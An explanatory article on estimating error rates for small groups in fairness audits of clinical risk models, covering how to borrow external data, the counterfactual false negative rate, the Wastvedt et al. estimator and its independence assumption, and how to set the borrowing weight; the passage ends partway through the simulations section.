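# Borrowing external data to estimate a small group's error rate in fairness audits

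## Why error rates for small groups are unstable, and what borrowing means

In a fairness audit, an auditor checks whether a prediction model makes mistakes more often for some groups of people than for others. A typical case is a hospital model that scores each patient's risk of being readmitted within 30 days. The hospital picks a cut-off that turns each score into a binary prediction, high risk or low risk, and staff direct extra care to the high-risk patients. The auditor samples patients from the population where the model is used, records each patient's prediction and outcome (readmitted or not), and compares error rates across protected groups, such as races, sexes or age bands. This sample is called the internal data.

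### The false negative rate and its denominator

The model can err in two ways. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of people who have the outcome whom the model marked as low risk. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of people without the outcome whom the model marked as high risk. A model with equal rates of both kinds in every group satisfies a criterion that the fairness literature calls equalized odds. A false negative in a hospital is a patient who needed help and missed out on it, while a false positive uses up care that someone else could have had. Which is worse depends on the case, but the FNR is usually the harder one to estimate, because outcomes such as readmission are uncommon. For any group:

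FNR = (members with the outcome whom the model marked as low risk) ÷ (all members with the outcome)

The FNR excludes patients who stayed well, so a group can be large in the audit sample and still contribute very few people to its own FNR. *Same Model, Different People* (Zhang and Chu, 2026), a study of how computer arithmetic affects audits, tested readmission models on 19,938 hospital encounters, of which 11.6% led to readmission. The smallest true positive rates by race (1 minus the FNR) were calculated from 43 and 31 readmitted encounters. *Counterfactual fairness for small subgroups* (Wastvedt, Huling and Wolfson, 2023) audited a COVID-19 model on 3,649 patients. Roughly 500 were Black or African American, and that group had 11 false negatives.

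Combining characteristics makes groups even smaller. In *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024) count 2,592 groups formed by combining three yes-or-no attributes, one attribute with three values, nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities. If a sample of 19,938 people were spread evenly over these groups, each would have fewer than eight people, counting both those with the outcome and those without it.

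Suppose the internal data contain 12 members of a small group who had the outcome, and the model marked 6 of them as low risk. The estimated FNR is 0.50. Its standard error, the typical distance between such an estimate and the true value, is √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 12), or about 0.14. A 95% Wilson interval, a confidence interval suited to small samples, runs from about 0.25 to 0.75. If the majority group's FNR is 0.30, the auditor cannot tell whether the small group fares much worse, about the same or slightly better. Narrowing the interval to 0.10 either side of the estimate would take a little over 90 group members with the outcome, or roughly 800 members in total at the readmission rate above.

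An auditor who ignores this uncertainty can miss a real gap or report one that doesn't exist. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) describes simulations that planted the same gap of 0.15 in groups of different sizes. The test detected it in about 9% of runs when the group had 5 members and in about 95% when it had 120. The paper advises treating an undetected gap in a small group as unresolved, which is sensible because failing to detect a gap among 5 people is almost no evidence that there isn't one. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) adds that a very small group may never yield conclusive evidence of bias, however large the disparity.

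Small samples can also cause the opposite problem, a false alarm. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) trained and audited models on 20 random splits of standard datasets. For one small group, a rule based only on the estimated gap in selection rates would have declared a violation in roughly half of the splits, so the verdict depended on which people happened to be in the test set.

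Published FNRs show the same pattern in milder form. *Intersectional and Marginal Debiasing in Prediction Models for Emergency Admissions* reports that one model had an FNR of 0.218 for American Indian or Alaska Native men, with a 95% interval of 0.165 to 0.289. For White women, the FNR was 0.161, with an interval of 0.145 to 0.174, less than a quarter as wide.

### Dropping and merging small groups

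Auditors commonly respond by leaving small groups out. Zhang and Chu computed error rates only for groups with at least 30 positive and 30 negative cases. Wang, Ramaswamy and Russakovsky (2022), in *Towards Intersectionality in Machine Learning*, used the same two minimums and also required 300 people per group. Medical guidance does not rule this out. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, expect researchers to check performance by sex and ethnic group, "especially when sample sizes are large enough", but warn that many validation studies are too small.

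Under New York City's bias audit rule for automated hiring tools, an auditor can leave a category with less than 2% of the data out of the impact ratios, which compare each category's selection rate with the highest one. The auditor must justify the exclusion and still publish the category's size and selection rate. Because these audits measure who gets selected, they don't need outcome data and don't have the small denominator of the false negative rate. Even so, the rule's worked example includes only 17 Native American or Alaska Native women, although it pools applicants from several employers.

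A minimum of 30 positive cases would exclude the group with 12 from the audit, even though an FNR of 0.50 warrants further investigation.

The alternative is to merge small groups until the interval is acceptably narrow. Suppose the auditor combines the group of 12 with a neighbouring group in which 60 people had the outcome and the model missed 9, an FNR of 0.15. The merged FNR is 15 out of 72, or 0.21. Its interval is much narrower, but it is a passable estimate only for the larger group. Wastvedt and colleagues had this problem in an earlier audit of their COVID-19 model, where they could separate patients only into white, Black or African American, and everyone else. The last category included both Asian and American Indian patients, and they concluded that it was of little use. Even in the later audit, they placed 14 Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander patients with the Asian group.

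There is good evidence that such mergers hide real differences. *Coarse race data conceals disparities in clinical risk score performance* (Movva, Shanmugam and colleagues, 2023) examined 418,000 emergency visits to a Boston hospital whose records divide four broad racial groups into 26 finer ones. It covered three outcomes and four performance measures, including the FNR and FPR. In 9 of the 12 combinations, performance varied more between the finer groups inside a broad group than between the broad groups. For predictions of hospitalisation, every broad group contained at least one finer group whose FNR differed significantly from the broad group's. Brazilian patients, whom the records count as White, had a higher FNR than White patients as a whole.

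Noise could explain why the finer groups varied more, since estimates for small groups scatter more. Movva and colleagues checked this by shrinking the broad groups to the average size of the finer ones and repeating the comparison, and the broad groups still varied less. The results come from one hospital, so the same gaps may not appear elsewhere. But the finer groups also differed in how often outcomes occurred, in patients' symptoms and in how symptoms related to outcomes, so it is unlikely that broad groups hide differences only in a few risk scores.

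### Borrowing, and what it costs

Borrowing keeps the small group separate and adds information about it from external data, a larger dataset from outside the audit sample. In the running example, the external data contain 300 members of the same group who had the outcome, and the model missed 60 of them. The external FNR is 0.20, with a 95% Wilson interval from 0.16 to 0.25.

The simplest way to borrow is to average the two estimates:

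combined FNR = (1 − w) × 0.50 + w × 0.20

Here w is the borrowing weight, a number from 0 (ignore the external data) to 1 (full use). A weight of 0.5 gives an estimate of 0.35. An auditor who pools the two datasets gets 66 misses among 312 people, or 0.21, which is equivalent to choosing a weight of 0.96, perhaps without noticing. Merging two groups is the same operation, with a neighbouring group in place of the external data and a weight that depends only on head counts.

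Whether 0.35 or 0.21 improves on 0.50 depends on the true FNR in the internal population, which is unknown. Bias is the difference between an estimate's average over repeated samples and the true value. Variance measures how much the estimate scatters from sample to sample. Mean squared error (MSE), which is squared bias plus variance, measures total error. The internal estimate is unbiased but has a large variance. The external estimate has a tiny variance, 0.2 × 0.8 ÷ 300 or about 0.0005, but it is biased whenever the two populations have different FNRs.

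The table compares ignoring the external data with relying on them entirely, assuming a true external FNR of 0.20. Relative MSE is the MSE of the estimate that uses external data divided by the MSE of the internal-only estimate, so a value above 1 means that borrowing made the estimate less accurate.

| True internal FNR | MSE, internal only | Squared bias, external only | MSE, external only | Relative MSE |
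|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.0133 | 0 | 0.0005 | 0.04 |
| 0.30 | 0.0175 | 0.0100 | 0.0105 | 0.60 |
| 0.50 | 0.0208 | 0.0900 | 0.0905 | 4.35 |

If the true internal FNR is 0.30, the external figure is wrong by 0.10 but is still a better estimate than the internal one. If the true FNR is 0.50, relying on the external data more than quadruples the total error. Both values lie inside the interval from 0.25 to 0.75, so we cannot tell from the internal data which row applies. A larger external dataset would not help either. With 30,000 external cases, the variance would nearly disappear, but if the true FNR is 0.50, the squared bias of 0.09 would remain.

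The gap between 0.50 and 0.20 suggests divergence, which is a difference between the internal and external distributions that affects the quantity the auditor borrows. If the true internal FNR were 0.20, a sample of 12 would contain six or more misses only about 2% of the time. A smaller divergence would be hard to detect in so few cases, so the shortage of internal data that makes borrowing attractive also makes it hard to check.

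### Three kinds of external data

The 300 external cases come with both outcomes and predictions, which is most convenient. Such records might come from another hospital that runs the same model, or from an external validation study, in which researchers test an existing model on new data. If the records include the model's inputs but not its predictions, the auditor can run the model to generate them. The auditor can then calculate the external FNR by counting, and the main worry is whether it matches the internal FNR.

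Other datasets have predictions but no outcomes. A hospital may have scored thousands of recent patients whose 30-day follow-up has not ended, or establishing the outcome may require a costly review of each case. An auditor cannot count false negatives in these unlabelled records, but can see how the model's scores are distributed in each group. If the auditor can learn from the internal data how scores relate to outcomes, they can apply that relation to the unlabelled scores to estimate each group's error rate. However, the learned relation may be wrong for the small group or may not carry over to the unlabelled records.

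Some records contain people's characteristics and group membership but no predictions or outcomes. Wastvedt and colleagues have in mind patients in the same electronic record system who never received a risk score. This kind of data is the easiest to find. It cannot supply an external FNR, such as 0.20, but it can be used to fit a group-membership model, h, which gives the probability that a person belongs to a group given their other recorded characteristics. An estimator that includes h as one component can borrow that component alone. Only the relation between characteristics and membership must then agree between the datasets.

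### When the prediction changes the outcome

So far we have assumed that the model's predictions don't affect the outcome. In medicine, a high-risk prediction often prompts treatment, and successful treatment prevents the outcome. Suppose a model misses 6 of the 12 people in a group who have the outcome, so its ordinary FNR is 0.50. It also marks 8 others as high risk, and treatment prevents the outcome in all 8. The model was right about these 8 people, but they count as false positives and are left out of the FNR's denominator. Without treatment, 20 people would have had the outcome and the model would have missed 6 of them, a rate of 0.30. Now take a second group with 12 outcomes, 6 misses and no treatment. Its ordinary FNR is also 0.50, so an auditor would find no disparity, although the model misses 30% of the people at risk in the first group and 50% in the second. Wastvedt, Huling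 and Wolfson (2023), in *An intersectional framework for counterfactual fairness in risk prediction*, warn of this false reassurance when one group receives treatment more often or benefits more from it. Neher and Wolfson (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance*, describe a related effect in which a model with accurate risk estimates can appear to overestimate risk after effective treatment.

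The remedy is to define errors against the outcome that would have followed without treatment, as Coston, Mishler and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness*, proposed for settings such as child welfare, where an investigation can avert the harm that a model predicts. The counterfactual false negative rate (cFNR) is the share marked low risk among people who would have the outcome if left untreated. Mishler, Kennedy and Chouldechova, in *Fairness in Risk Assessment Instruments* (2020), set it beside the ordinary rate. With S for the binary prediction (0 means low risk), A for the group, Y for the observed outcome and Y⁰ for the outcome without treatment:

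FNR = P(S = 0 | Y = 1, A = a)

cFNR = P(S = 0 | Y⁰ = 1, A = a)

The word "counterfactual" in cFNR refers to treatment, not to what a model would have predicted if a person had belonged to another race or sex, which is a separate line of research. When nobody receives treatment, as in the running example, the cFNR equals the ordinary false negative rate.

Nobody observes Y⁰ for a treated patient, so the auditor has to infer it from untreated patients with similar records. For this to work, Coston and colleagues explain, the records must capture everything that influenced both the treatment decision and the untreated outcome, which no one can test, and every patient must have had some chance of going untreated. A common method then gives extra weight to untreated patients of a kind that is usually treated. If only one in four such patients went untreated, that one counts as four. Treated patients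 contribute nothing directly to the group's cFNR. If 12 group members fell ill, 4 of them despite treatment, the estimate would rest on the other 8. Wastvedt and colleagues designed the estimator in the next section to use more of the sample.

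## An estimator that borrows only group-membership information

The estimator in *Counterfactual fairness for small subgroups* replaces most of the counting inside a small group with predictions from models fitted to the whole audit sample. One of these models, the group-membership model h, can also be trained on external data. Wastvedt and colleagues posted the paper as a preprint in October 2023 and revised it in January 2024. Their method builds on the weighted estimator from their earlier paper and still uses it for one component.

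### The records that the weighted estimator discards

The weighted estimator needs a propensity score, written π. This is the probability that a patient receives treatment, given their group, their other recorded characteristics (the covariates, X) and the model's prediction. Wastvedt and colleagues give each untreated patient a weight of 1/(1 − π) and add up the weights:

cFNR(a) = Σ [(1 − D)(1 − S) Y 1(A = a) / (1 − π)] ÷ Σ [(1 − D) Y 1(A = a) / (1 − π)]

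D is 1 for a treated patient and 0 for an untreated one, and 1(A = a) is 1 for members of the group and 0 for everyone else. A single factor of zero removes a patient from the sum, so the denominator includes only untreated group members who had the outcome, and the numerator includes only those the model also marked as low risk.

The formula requires the two conditions from Coston and colleagues, known in causal inference as ignorability (complete records of what drove both treatment and Y⁰) and positivity (some chance of going untreated). It also requires consistency, meaning that an untreated patient's recorded outcome is their Y⁰.

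In the group where 12 members had the outcome, 4 had it despite treatment. Suppose the model marked 5 of the other 8 as low risk and 3 as high risk, and that one in five patients like the low-risk 5 received treatment, compared with three in five patients like the high-risk 3. The weights are then 1.25 and 2.5, so the estimated cFNR is 6.25 ÷ 13.75, or 0.45. If one of the 3 high-risk patients had stayed well, the estimate would have been 6.25 ÷ 11.25, or 0.56.

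If the group has 100 members in the sample, 92 of them add nothing to either sum, and neither does anyone from another group. These patients help only to fit the propensity score. The method also needs at least one untreated patient in every combination of outcome and prediction within the group. In their first audit of the COVID-19 model, Wastvedt and colleagues could not compute a confidence interval for the cFNR of younger Black patients because the group was too small for the estimate to vary across resamples.

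### Rewriting the rate with Bayes' rule

Wastvedt and colleagues avoided this problem by rewriting the group's rate as the overall rate multiplied by a correction. They adapted the idea from the statistician Bradley Efron, who had rewritten false discovery rates for subgroups in the same way. Below, a "case" is a person who would have the outcome if left untreated, and a "miss" is a case the model marked as low risk.

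The derivation takes three lines:

cFNR(a) = P(S = 0 | Y⁰ = 1, A = a)

= P(S = 0, A = a | Y⁰ = 1) ÷ P(A = a | Y⁰ = 1)

= P(S = 0 | Y⁰ = 1) × P(A = a | Y⁰ = 1, S = 0) ÷ P(A = a | Y⁰ = 1)

The second line is the definition of a conditional probability. The third splits the joint probability in the numerator into the chance that a case is a miss and the chance that a miss belongs to the group. In words:

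group cFNR = overall cFNR × (group's share of misses ÷ group's share of cases)

Suppose the overall cFNR is 0.30, and the group makes up 5% of misses but only 4% of cases. Its cFNR is 0.30 × 0.05 ÷ 0.04 = 0.375. Out of 1,000 cases, 300 would be misses, and the group would have 40 of the cases and 15 of the misses, which again gives 15 ÷ 40 = 0.375. When the ratio of the group's share of misses to its share of cases is above 1, the model misses the group's cases more often than cases overall. Swapping the outcome and the prediction gives the corresponding formula for the counterfactual false positive rate.

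This is an identity, so it contains no new information. If an auditor estimated all three terms with the weighted sums above, everything would cancel except the old estimate. The benefit comes from estimating the two shares differently, which requires an additional assumption.

### From the identity to an estimate

The additional assumption is that Y⁰ is independent of group membership given the covariates. In other words, two patients with the same covariates have the same chance of falling ill without treatment, whichever groups they belong to. The auditor can then use one outcome model for everybody, or more exactly two versions of it:

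μ₀(X) = P(Y = 1 | D = 0, S = 0, X)

μ₀*(X) = P(Y = 1 | D = 0, X)

Both give a patient's risk without treatment. The first applies to patients the model marked as low risk, and the second does not use the prediction. Neither includes the patient's group.

To find the group's share of misses, start with the probability that a person belongs to the group, is marked low risk and is a case. This equals the average, over all patients, of 1(A = a) × 1(S = 0) × P(Y⁰ = 1 | A, S, X). Independence allows us to drop A from the last term. Ignorability and consistency then allow us to replace it with the observed risk among untreated patients, μ₀(X). Dividing by the same average over low-risk patients from every group gives:

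share of misses = Σ μ₀(X) over low-risk members of the group ÷ Σ μ₀(X) over all low-risk patients

The group's share of cases uses independence differently. At any given X, the chance that a person is both a group member and a case becomes a simple product, h(X, a) × μ₀*(X), where h is the group-membership model. This leads to:

share of cases = Σ μ₀*(X) h(X, a) over all patients ÷ Σ μ₀*(X) over all patients

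A low-risk group member with a predicted risk of 0.08 now adds 0.08 to the group's misses, regardless of whether they were treated or fell ill. All of the group's low-risk members contribute to the estimate, instead of only the 5 who fell ill untreated. Even a group with no observed misses gets an estimate above zero. Every patient in the sample contributes a little to the share of cases, since each has some probability of belonging to the group.

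The overall cFNR still comes from the weighted estimator, now applied to all groups together, which gives it enough cases to be stable. This is the only step that uses the propensity score. If a poor propensity model gives an overall rate of 0.33 instead of 0.30, the group's estimate rises from 0.375 to 0.41, and every other group's estimate rises by the same 10%, so the ratio between any two groups' estimated rates stays the same.

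| Component | What it estimates | Fields that a record must contain |
|---|---|---|
| Propensity score, π | Chance of treatment | Treatment, prediction, group, covariates |
| Overall cFNR | Share of all cases marked low risk | Outcome, treatment, prediction, plus π |
| Outcome model μ₀ | Untreated risk of low-risk patients | Outcome, treatment, prediction, covariates |
| Outcome model μ₀* | Untreated risk of patients in general | Outcome, treatment, covariates |
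| Group-membership model, h | Chance of belonging to the group | Group, covariates |

An auditor can fit the outcome models with logistic regression or a more flexible method. Wastvedt and colleagues also tried the Super Learner, which combines several machine learning models. To keep it from overfitting, they split the data into ten parts and predicted each part with models trained on the other nine.

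The new estimator relies on outcome models, although Wastvedt and colleagues preferred weighting in their earlier paper. They did so partly because clinicians base treatment decisions on familiar combinations of variables, while outcomes are complex biological processes and much harder to model. The new estimator uses a treatment model for the overall rate and outcome models for everything that distinguishes one group from another. They acknowledge that extra models create more chances for misspecification, though it had little effect in the scenarios they simulated.

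The weighted estimator also always lies between 0 and 1, because its numerator is part of its denominator, whereas the new estimator can exceed 1. For example, if the group's estimated share of misses were 16% and its share of cases 4%, the formula would return 1.2.

### Where external data enter

The estimator uses external data only to fit h, so the external records need only the fields in the last row of the table. The auditor uses h to compute a membership probability for each internal patient, then blends it with the probability from an internal model. The borrowing weight depends on how well the blend predicts the internal patients' actual groups. In the hospital audit, the weight was 0.004, so the external data had almost no influence.

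Because the auditor evaluates h on internal patients, the external population can be much older or sicker without causing any error. But h must have the right level as well as the right shape. Suppose that, at every value of the covariates, the group is twice as common in the external data as in the internal data. An estimator that borrows h fully would double the group's share of cases, from 0.04 to 0.08, and halve its estimated cFNR, from 0.375 to 0.19. The model's performance on the group would look much better only because the external hospital serves more of the group's members.

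If the external records lack some of the covariates, the external h can use only the rest. The product h × μ₀* then gives the right share of cases only if Y⁰ is independent of group given those covariates alone, which is a stronger assumption than independence given the full list.

The possible gain is small because even a perfect h determines only the group's share of cases. The group's share of misses still depends on which group members happen to be in the internal sample, on their predictions and on an internal outcome model. If the share of cases were known to be 0.04 but the share of misses could plausibly range from 0.03 to 0.07, the cFNR could still be anywhere from 0.23 to 0.53.

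Borrowing can make the estimate more variable even when the two populations are identical, because an external h does not reflect chance variation in the number of group members sampled. Suppose the auditor expects 50 group members in the sample and by chance gets 60, with the usual mix of covariates and predictions. The group's share of misses rises from 0.05 to 0.06. If h is fitted to the same sample, its fitted probabilities add up to roughly 60, so the group's estimated share of cases rises from 0.04 to 0.048 and the estimate stays at 0.375. If h is fitted to external data, the estimated share of cases stays at 0.04 and the estimate rises to 0.45. A large external dataset therefore removes the error in fitting h, but it also removes this useful cancellation.

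The first simulations in the small-subgroups paper fit this account. Wastvedt and colleagues created four groups from two yes-or-no characteristics, with internal samples of 100 to 2,000 patients and an external dataset of 10,000, and repeated each setting 500 times. With 200 internal patients, every group had at least one repetition in which the old weighted estimator could not be computed, and for groups other than the majority this also happened in larger samples. The new estimator always returned a value and varied much less, but it did so with or without the external data, and the paper reports "little gain with data borrowing" in these settings. The reduction in variance is probably near the best the method can achieve, because the outcome models in these simulations had the correct form, which an auditor of a real hospital model cannot count on.

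Most of the improvement therefore comes from sharing one outcome model across groups, which borrows information within the internal data. This sharing depends on the independence assumption, and if that assumption fails, no amount of external data on group membership can make up for it.

### A disparity that the estimator cannot reveal

In a hypothetical sample of 1,000 untreated patients, 900 belong to a large group and 100 to a small one. The only covariate is whether a patient has been in hospital before, and half of each group have. The risk model marks patients with an earlier stay as high risk and the rest as low risk.

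Among patients with an earlier hospital stay, 40% of each group have the outcome. Among those without one, 10% of the large group and 30% of the small group have it. Perhaps members of the small group have had less access to hospitals, so the absence of an earlier stay is weaker evidence that they are in good health.

| | Large group | Small group |
|---|---|---|
| Cases with an earlier stay (marked high risk) | 180 of 450 | 20 of 50 |
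| Cases without an earlier stay (missed) | 45 of 450 | 15 of 50 |
| True cFNR | 45/225 = 0.20 | 15/35 = 0.43 |
| Estimated cFNR | 0.23 | 0.23 |

The model misses cases in the small group more than twice as often as in the large group, yet the estimator returns the same rate for both. The outcome model doesn't include group membership, so it combines the small group's 15 missed cases with the large group's 45 and assigns everyone without an earlier stay a risk of 12% (60 cases among 500 patients). At that risk, the small group's 50 such patients account for 6 misses, or 10% of the 60. The group's share of cases is also 10%, since h is 0.10 for every patient. The ratio of the two shares is 1, so the group's estimated cFNR equals the overall rate, 60 ÷ 260 or 0.23.

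These figures have no sampling error, so a larger sample would give the same answer. External data could confirm that h is 0.10 at both levels of the covariate, but that would not help either. An auditor who counted the small group's misses would find 15 out of 35.

The estimator works when a disparity comes from the predictions themselves. Suppose the two groups have the same risks, 40% with an earlier stay and 10% without, but the model fails to flag half of the small group's patients who have had one. The group's unflagged patients then include 50 at 10% risk and 25 at 40%, so 15 of the 25 expected cases are missed. The estimator returns the true rate of 0.60. An auditor can therefore rely on it to find a model that marks similar patients differently by group, or one that does badly on the kinds of patients who are common in a group. It misses disparities that arise when a covariate carries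 a different risk in one group than in another.

The size of the error follows from a result that Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Under Unawareness*, derived for a related problem. American lenders often may not ask applicants about race, so auditors estimate it from surnames and addresses. Chen and colleagues studied an estimator that counts each applicant fractionally, by their probability of belonging to a group, just as h does here. With a very large sample, they proved, the estimated outcome rate for a group is off by

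−E[Cov(1(A = a), Y | Z)] ÷ P(A = a)

where Z stands for the variables that predict membership. The covariance measures how far group membership and the outcome still go together among people with the same Z. In the hospital example it is 0.018 for patients without an earlier stay and zero for the others, for an average of 0.009. Dividing by the group's share, 0.10, gives 0.09. The estimator therefore finds 26 cases per 100 members of the small group instead of 35. The misses are short by the same 9, which turns 15/35 into 6/26.

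Chen and colleagues tested their estimator on about 17 million mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012 that recorded race. The estimator understated the gap in approval rates between groups when it used only the racial make-up of each applicant's neighbourhood. This result is weak evidence about hospital audits, because a medical record contains far more than an address and should leave less covariance. Chen and colleagues also point out that the error vanishes if Y is the output of an algorithm and Z includes all of its inputs. This exception covers automated lending decisions but not illness, which depends on many things that nobody records.

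### How much the assumption matters in practice

Wastvedt and colleagues report simulations in which their methods were robust to violations of the independence assumption. In another set of simulations, they let the probability of the untreated outcome depend on group as well as covariates, and bias stayed low with up to 20 covariates. These results are consistent with the example above because the bias depends on how much risk differs between groups after accounting for the covariates. The next table varies only the risk for small-group members without an earlier stay.

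| Small group's risk without an earlier stay | True cFNR | Estimated cFNR | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.11 | 0.19 | +0.08 |
| 10% (same as the large group) | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 15% | 0.27 | 0.21 | −0.06 |
| 20% | 0.33 | 0.22 | −0.12 |
| 30% | 0.43 | 0.23 | −0.20 |

For a very small group, some of these errors are tolerable. A bias of 0.06 is about half the standard error of a plain count among 12 cases, so the new estimator could easily have the lower MSE. At a risk of 30%, the bias is larger than that standard error, and collecting more data would not reduce it. The estimates also stay close to the overall rate, between 0.19 and 0.23, while the true cFNR runs from 0.11 to 0.43. An auditor who relies on them is therefore more likely to overlook a disparity than to report a false one, and the narrower interval would make the result look more trustworthy than it is.

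Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, used causal diagrams to describe six ways in which groups can differ. The outcome was independent of group given the covariates in only one of them, covariate shift. Under covariate shift, groups have different covariates, but the covariates lead to the outcome in the same way for everyone. An unrecorded cause that is more common in one group breaks the independence assumption, as in the hospital example.

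It also fails when the covariates are symptoms of the condition that the model predicts, even if the condition produces the same symptoms in every group. Suppose that, in two groups, a symptom appears in 80% of people who have a disease and 20% of people who don't. If 10% of the first group has the disease, a member with the symptom has a 31% chance of being ill. If 30% of the second group has it, the chance is 63%. A shared outcome model would assign both people the same risk, between 31% and 63%. Additional symptoms and test results shrink the difference, but they remove it only if they almost determine the diagnosis.

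The finer racial groups in Movva and colleagues' Boston data did differ in how symptoms related to outcomes.

Pfohl and colleagues describe one exception. If the covariates almost reveal a person's group, a flexible outcome model can learn each group's risks separately, even without a variable for group membership. For a small group, however, the model's predictions would then depend on the outcomes of the group's few members, which would bring back the variance that the estimator was meant to remove.

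Unlike ignorability, the independence assumption can be tested with data. Pfohl and colleagues suggest weighting each person in the whole population in proportion to P(A = a | X), which is the same function as h, so that the weighted population has the group's mix of covariates. If a model that doesn't use group membership performs differently on the group than on this weighted population, the outcome depends on group even after allowing for X.

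They tried this on US census data, with groups defined by race and ethnicity. When the task was to predict whether someone had public health insurance, the covariates generally failed to explain the differences in performance, and adding group membership improved predictions for nearly every group. The covariates explained more, and group membership added less, when the task was to predict an income above $50,000. Whether the assumption is reasonable therefore depends on the outcome being predicted, and an auditor cannot assume that it holds for one model because it held for another.

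In the hospital example, the weighted population has an FNR of 0.23 and the small group has one of 0.43, so the test would expose the problem. The estimator of Wastvedt and colleagues also returned 0.23, because the two calculations agree in large samples when nobody receives treatment and the risk model uses only X. Pfohl and colleagues treat this figure as a benchmark, the rate a group would have if it differed from the population only in its covariates, and compare the group's own rate with it. The estimator of Wastvedt and colleagues reports the benchmark as the group's rate.

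The test has little power when the sample is small, which is when the auditor most needs it. Suppose only 10 group members have no earlier stay and their true risk is 30%, which would produce about 3 cases. If their risk were 10%, as in the large group, 3 or more cases would still occur about 7% of the time. The auditor therefore could not reject the assumption, even though it is badly wrong.

An auditor who doubts the independence assumption can put group membership back into the outcome models. Wastvedt and colleagues did this in their earlier paper, in a regression estimator they used for comparison. With a correctly specified model, it did slightly better than weighting in their smaller samples, which had at least 1,000 patients. The auditor could still take h from external data, because the group's probability of being a case at a given X is h(X, a) multiplied by the group's own risk.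 But that risk has to be estimated from the group's own outcomes, and with 12 cases the estimate would be nearly as uncertain as the rate the auditor set out to estimate.

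## Setting the borrowing weight: simulations with diverging external data

To use external data, Wastvedt and colleagues fit the group-membership model, h, twice, once to the external records and once to the internal ones, and blend the two predictions for each internal patient:

h*(X, a) = α × h_E(X, a) + (1 − α) × h_I(X, a)

The subscripts stand for external and internal, and α (alpha) is the borrowing weight. If h_E assigns a patient a 6% chance of belonging to the group and h_I assigns 3%, a weight of 0.5 gives a blended probability of 4.5%. The same α applies to every patient and every group. The blended probability replaces h in the group's share of cases, and the rest of the estimator stays the same.

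### The bias from a fixed weight

Suppose an auditor picks α in advance, without checking whether the two populations agree. Wastvedt and colleagues give no formula for the resulting bias, but we can derive one from their published formulas. The group's estimated share of cases is an average of h over all patients, weighted by each patient's predicted risk. Blending two membership models therefore has the same effect as blending the two shares that they produce:

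blended share = α × external share + (1 − α) × internal share

Let the internal share be correct, and let the external model misstate the share by a fraction d, so that the external share is (1 + d) times the true one. The blended share is then (1 + α × d) times the true share. Since this share is the denominator of the estimator:

estimated cFNR = true cFNR ÷ (1 + α × d)

The formula holds when the sample is large and every other component is correct. If α is 0.5 and d is −0.5, the auditor divides by 0.75 and gets an estimate a third too high. The next table applies the formula to the group from the previous section, whose true cFNR was 0.375.

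| Error in the external share, d | Estimate at α = 0.1 | Estimate at α = 0.5 | Estimate at α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| −0.2 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| 0 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| +0.5 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| +1 | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.19 |

For small errors, the relative bias is close to −α × d, so with a fixed weight it is roughly proportional to the divergence. More internal data would not reduce it. Larger errors have asymmetric effects. At full weight, an external model that understates the share by half doubles the estimate, while one that overstates it by half lowers the estimate by only a third.

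An external model can get the group's overall size right and still have a large d, so comparing the group's head count in the two datasets would not reveal the error. Suppose the group makes up 4% of patients at every level of risk, half of all patients have a 40% risk of the outcome, and the other half have a 10% risk. An external model that estimates the group's share as 2% in the high-risk half and 6% in the low-risk half predicts the right number of group members. But most cases come from the high-risk half, so the model's estimate of the group's share of cases is 2.8% instead of 4%, and d is −0.30.

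The error falls almost entirely on the small group. Each patient's membership probabilities add up to 1, so if the external model halves a 4% group, the other groups' combined share rises only from 96% to 98%. At full weight, the small group's estimated cFNR would rise from 0.375 to 0.75, while the rate for all other patients would fall from 0.30 to 0.29. An auditor would report a very large disparity, most of which came from the external data.

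### Choosing the weight from the internal data

Wastvedt and colleagues choose the value of α at which h* best predicts internal patients' actual groups, as measured by the Brier score. For each patient, the auditor takes the predicted probability of each group, subtracts 1 for the patient's own group and 0 for the others, squares the differences and adds them up. The Brier score is the average of these sums over all patients, and lower is better. If the predicted probabilities for four groups are 0.70, 0.20, 0.06 and 0.04, a patient from the largest group contributes 0.14 and a patient from the smallest contributes 1.46.

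Hoessly (2025), in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, explains that the score suits probabilities because the true probabilities get a lower score on average than any others, a property called strict propriety. Hoessly also warns against comparing Brier scores across populations with different outcome rates, because even the true probabilities score differently in each. The auditor avoids this problem by scoring every candidate α on the same patients.

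Wastvedt and colleagues preferred the Brier score because it reflects both how well the model ranks patients and how closely its predicted probabilities match actual frequencies (calibration). They report similar simulation results with a multi-class version of the AUC (area under the ROC curve), which measures only ranking. The AUC is riskier for this estimator. If an external model doubles every patient's probability of belonging to a group, patients' ranking for that group stays the same, but at full weight the group's estimated cFNR falls by half.

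With the Brier score, an auditor can calculate the best weight directly. Setting the derivative of the score to zero gives

α = Σ (y − h_I)(h_E − h_I) ÷ Σ (h_E − h_I)²

where y is 1 for the patient's own group and 0 for the others, and the sums run over all patients and groups. A negative result means a weight of 0, and a result above 1 means a weight of 1. Suppose the auditor calculates this on patients whose records did not help to fit either model, and the two models' errors are unrelated. The typical weight is then about

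α ≈ V_I ÷ (V_I + V_E)

where V_I and V_E are the mean squared errors of the internal and external membership probabilities. If both models are typically wrong by 0.02, α is about 0.5. If the external model is wrong by 0.06 instead, its mean squared error is nine times as large and α falls to 0.1. The weight also falls as the internal sample grows, because V_I shrinks.

### Simulations with matching data

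Wastvedt and colleagues tested the procedure on simulated patients. They trained one risk model, a random forest, on 1,000 patients and used it in every scenario. They calculated its true error rates from another 50,000 patients. The smallest of the four groups had the rarer value of both yes-or-no characteristics. Both membership models were neural networks with one hidden layer of 100 units.

In the first set of simulations, most of the reduction in variance came from the reformulation (see the previous section). Adding 10,000 external records reduced the variance little further, even though these simulations included no deliberate divergence between the datasets.

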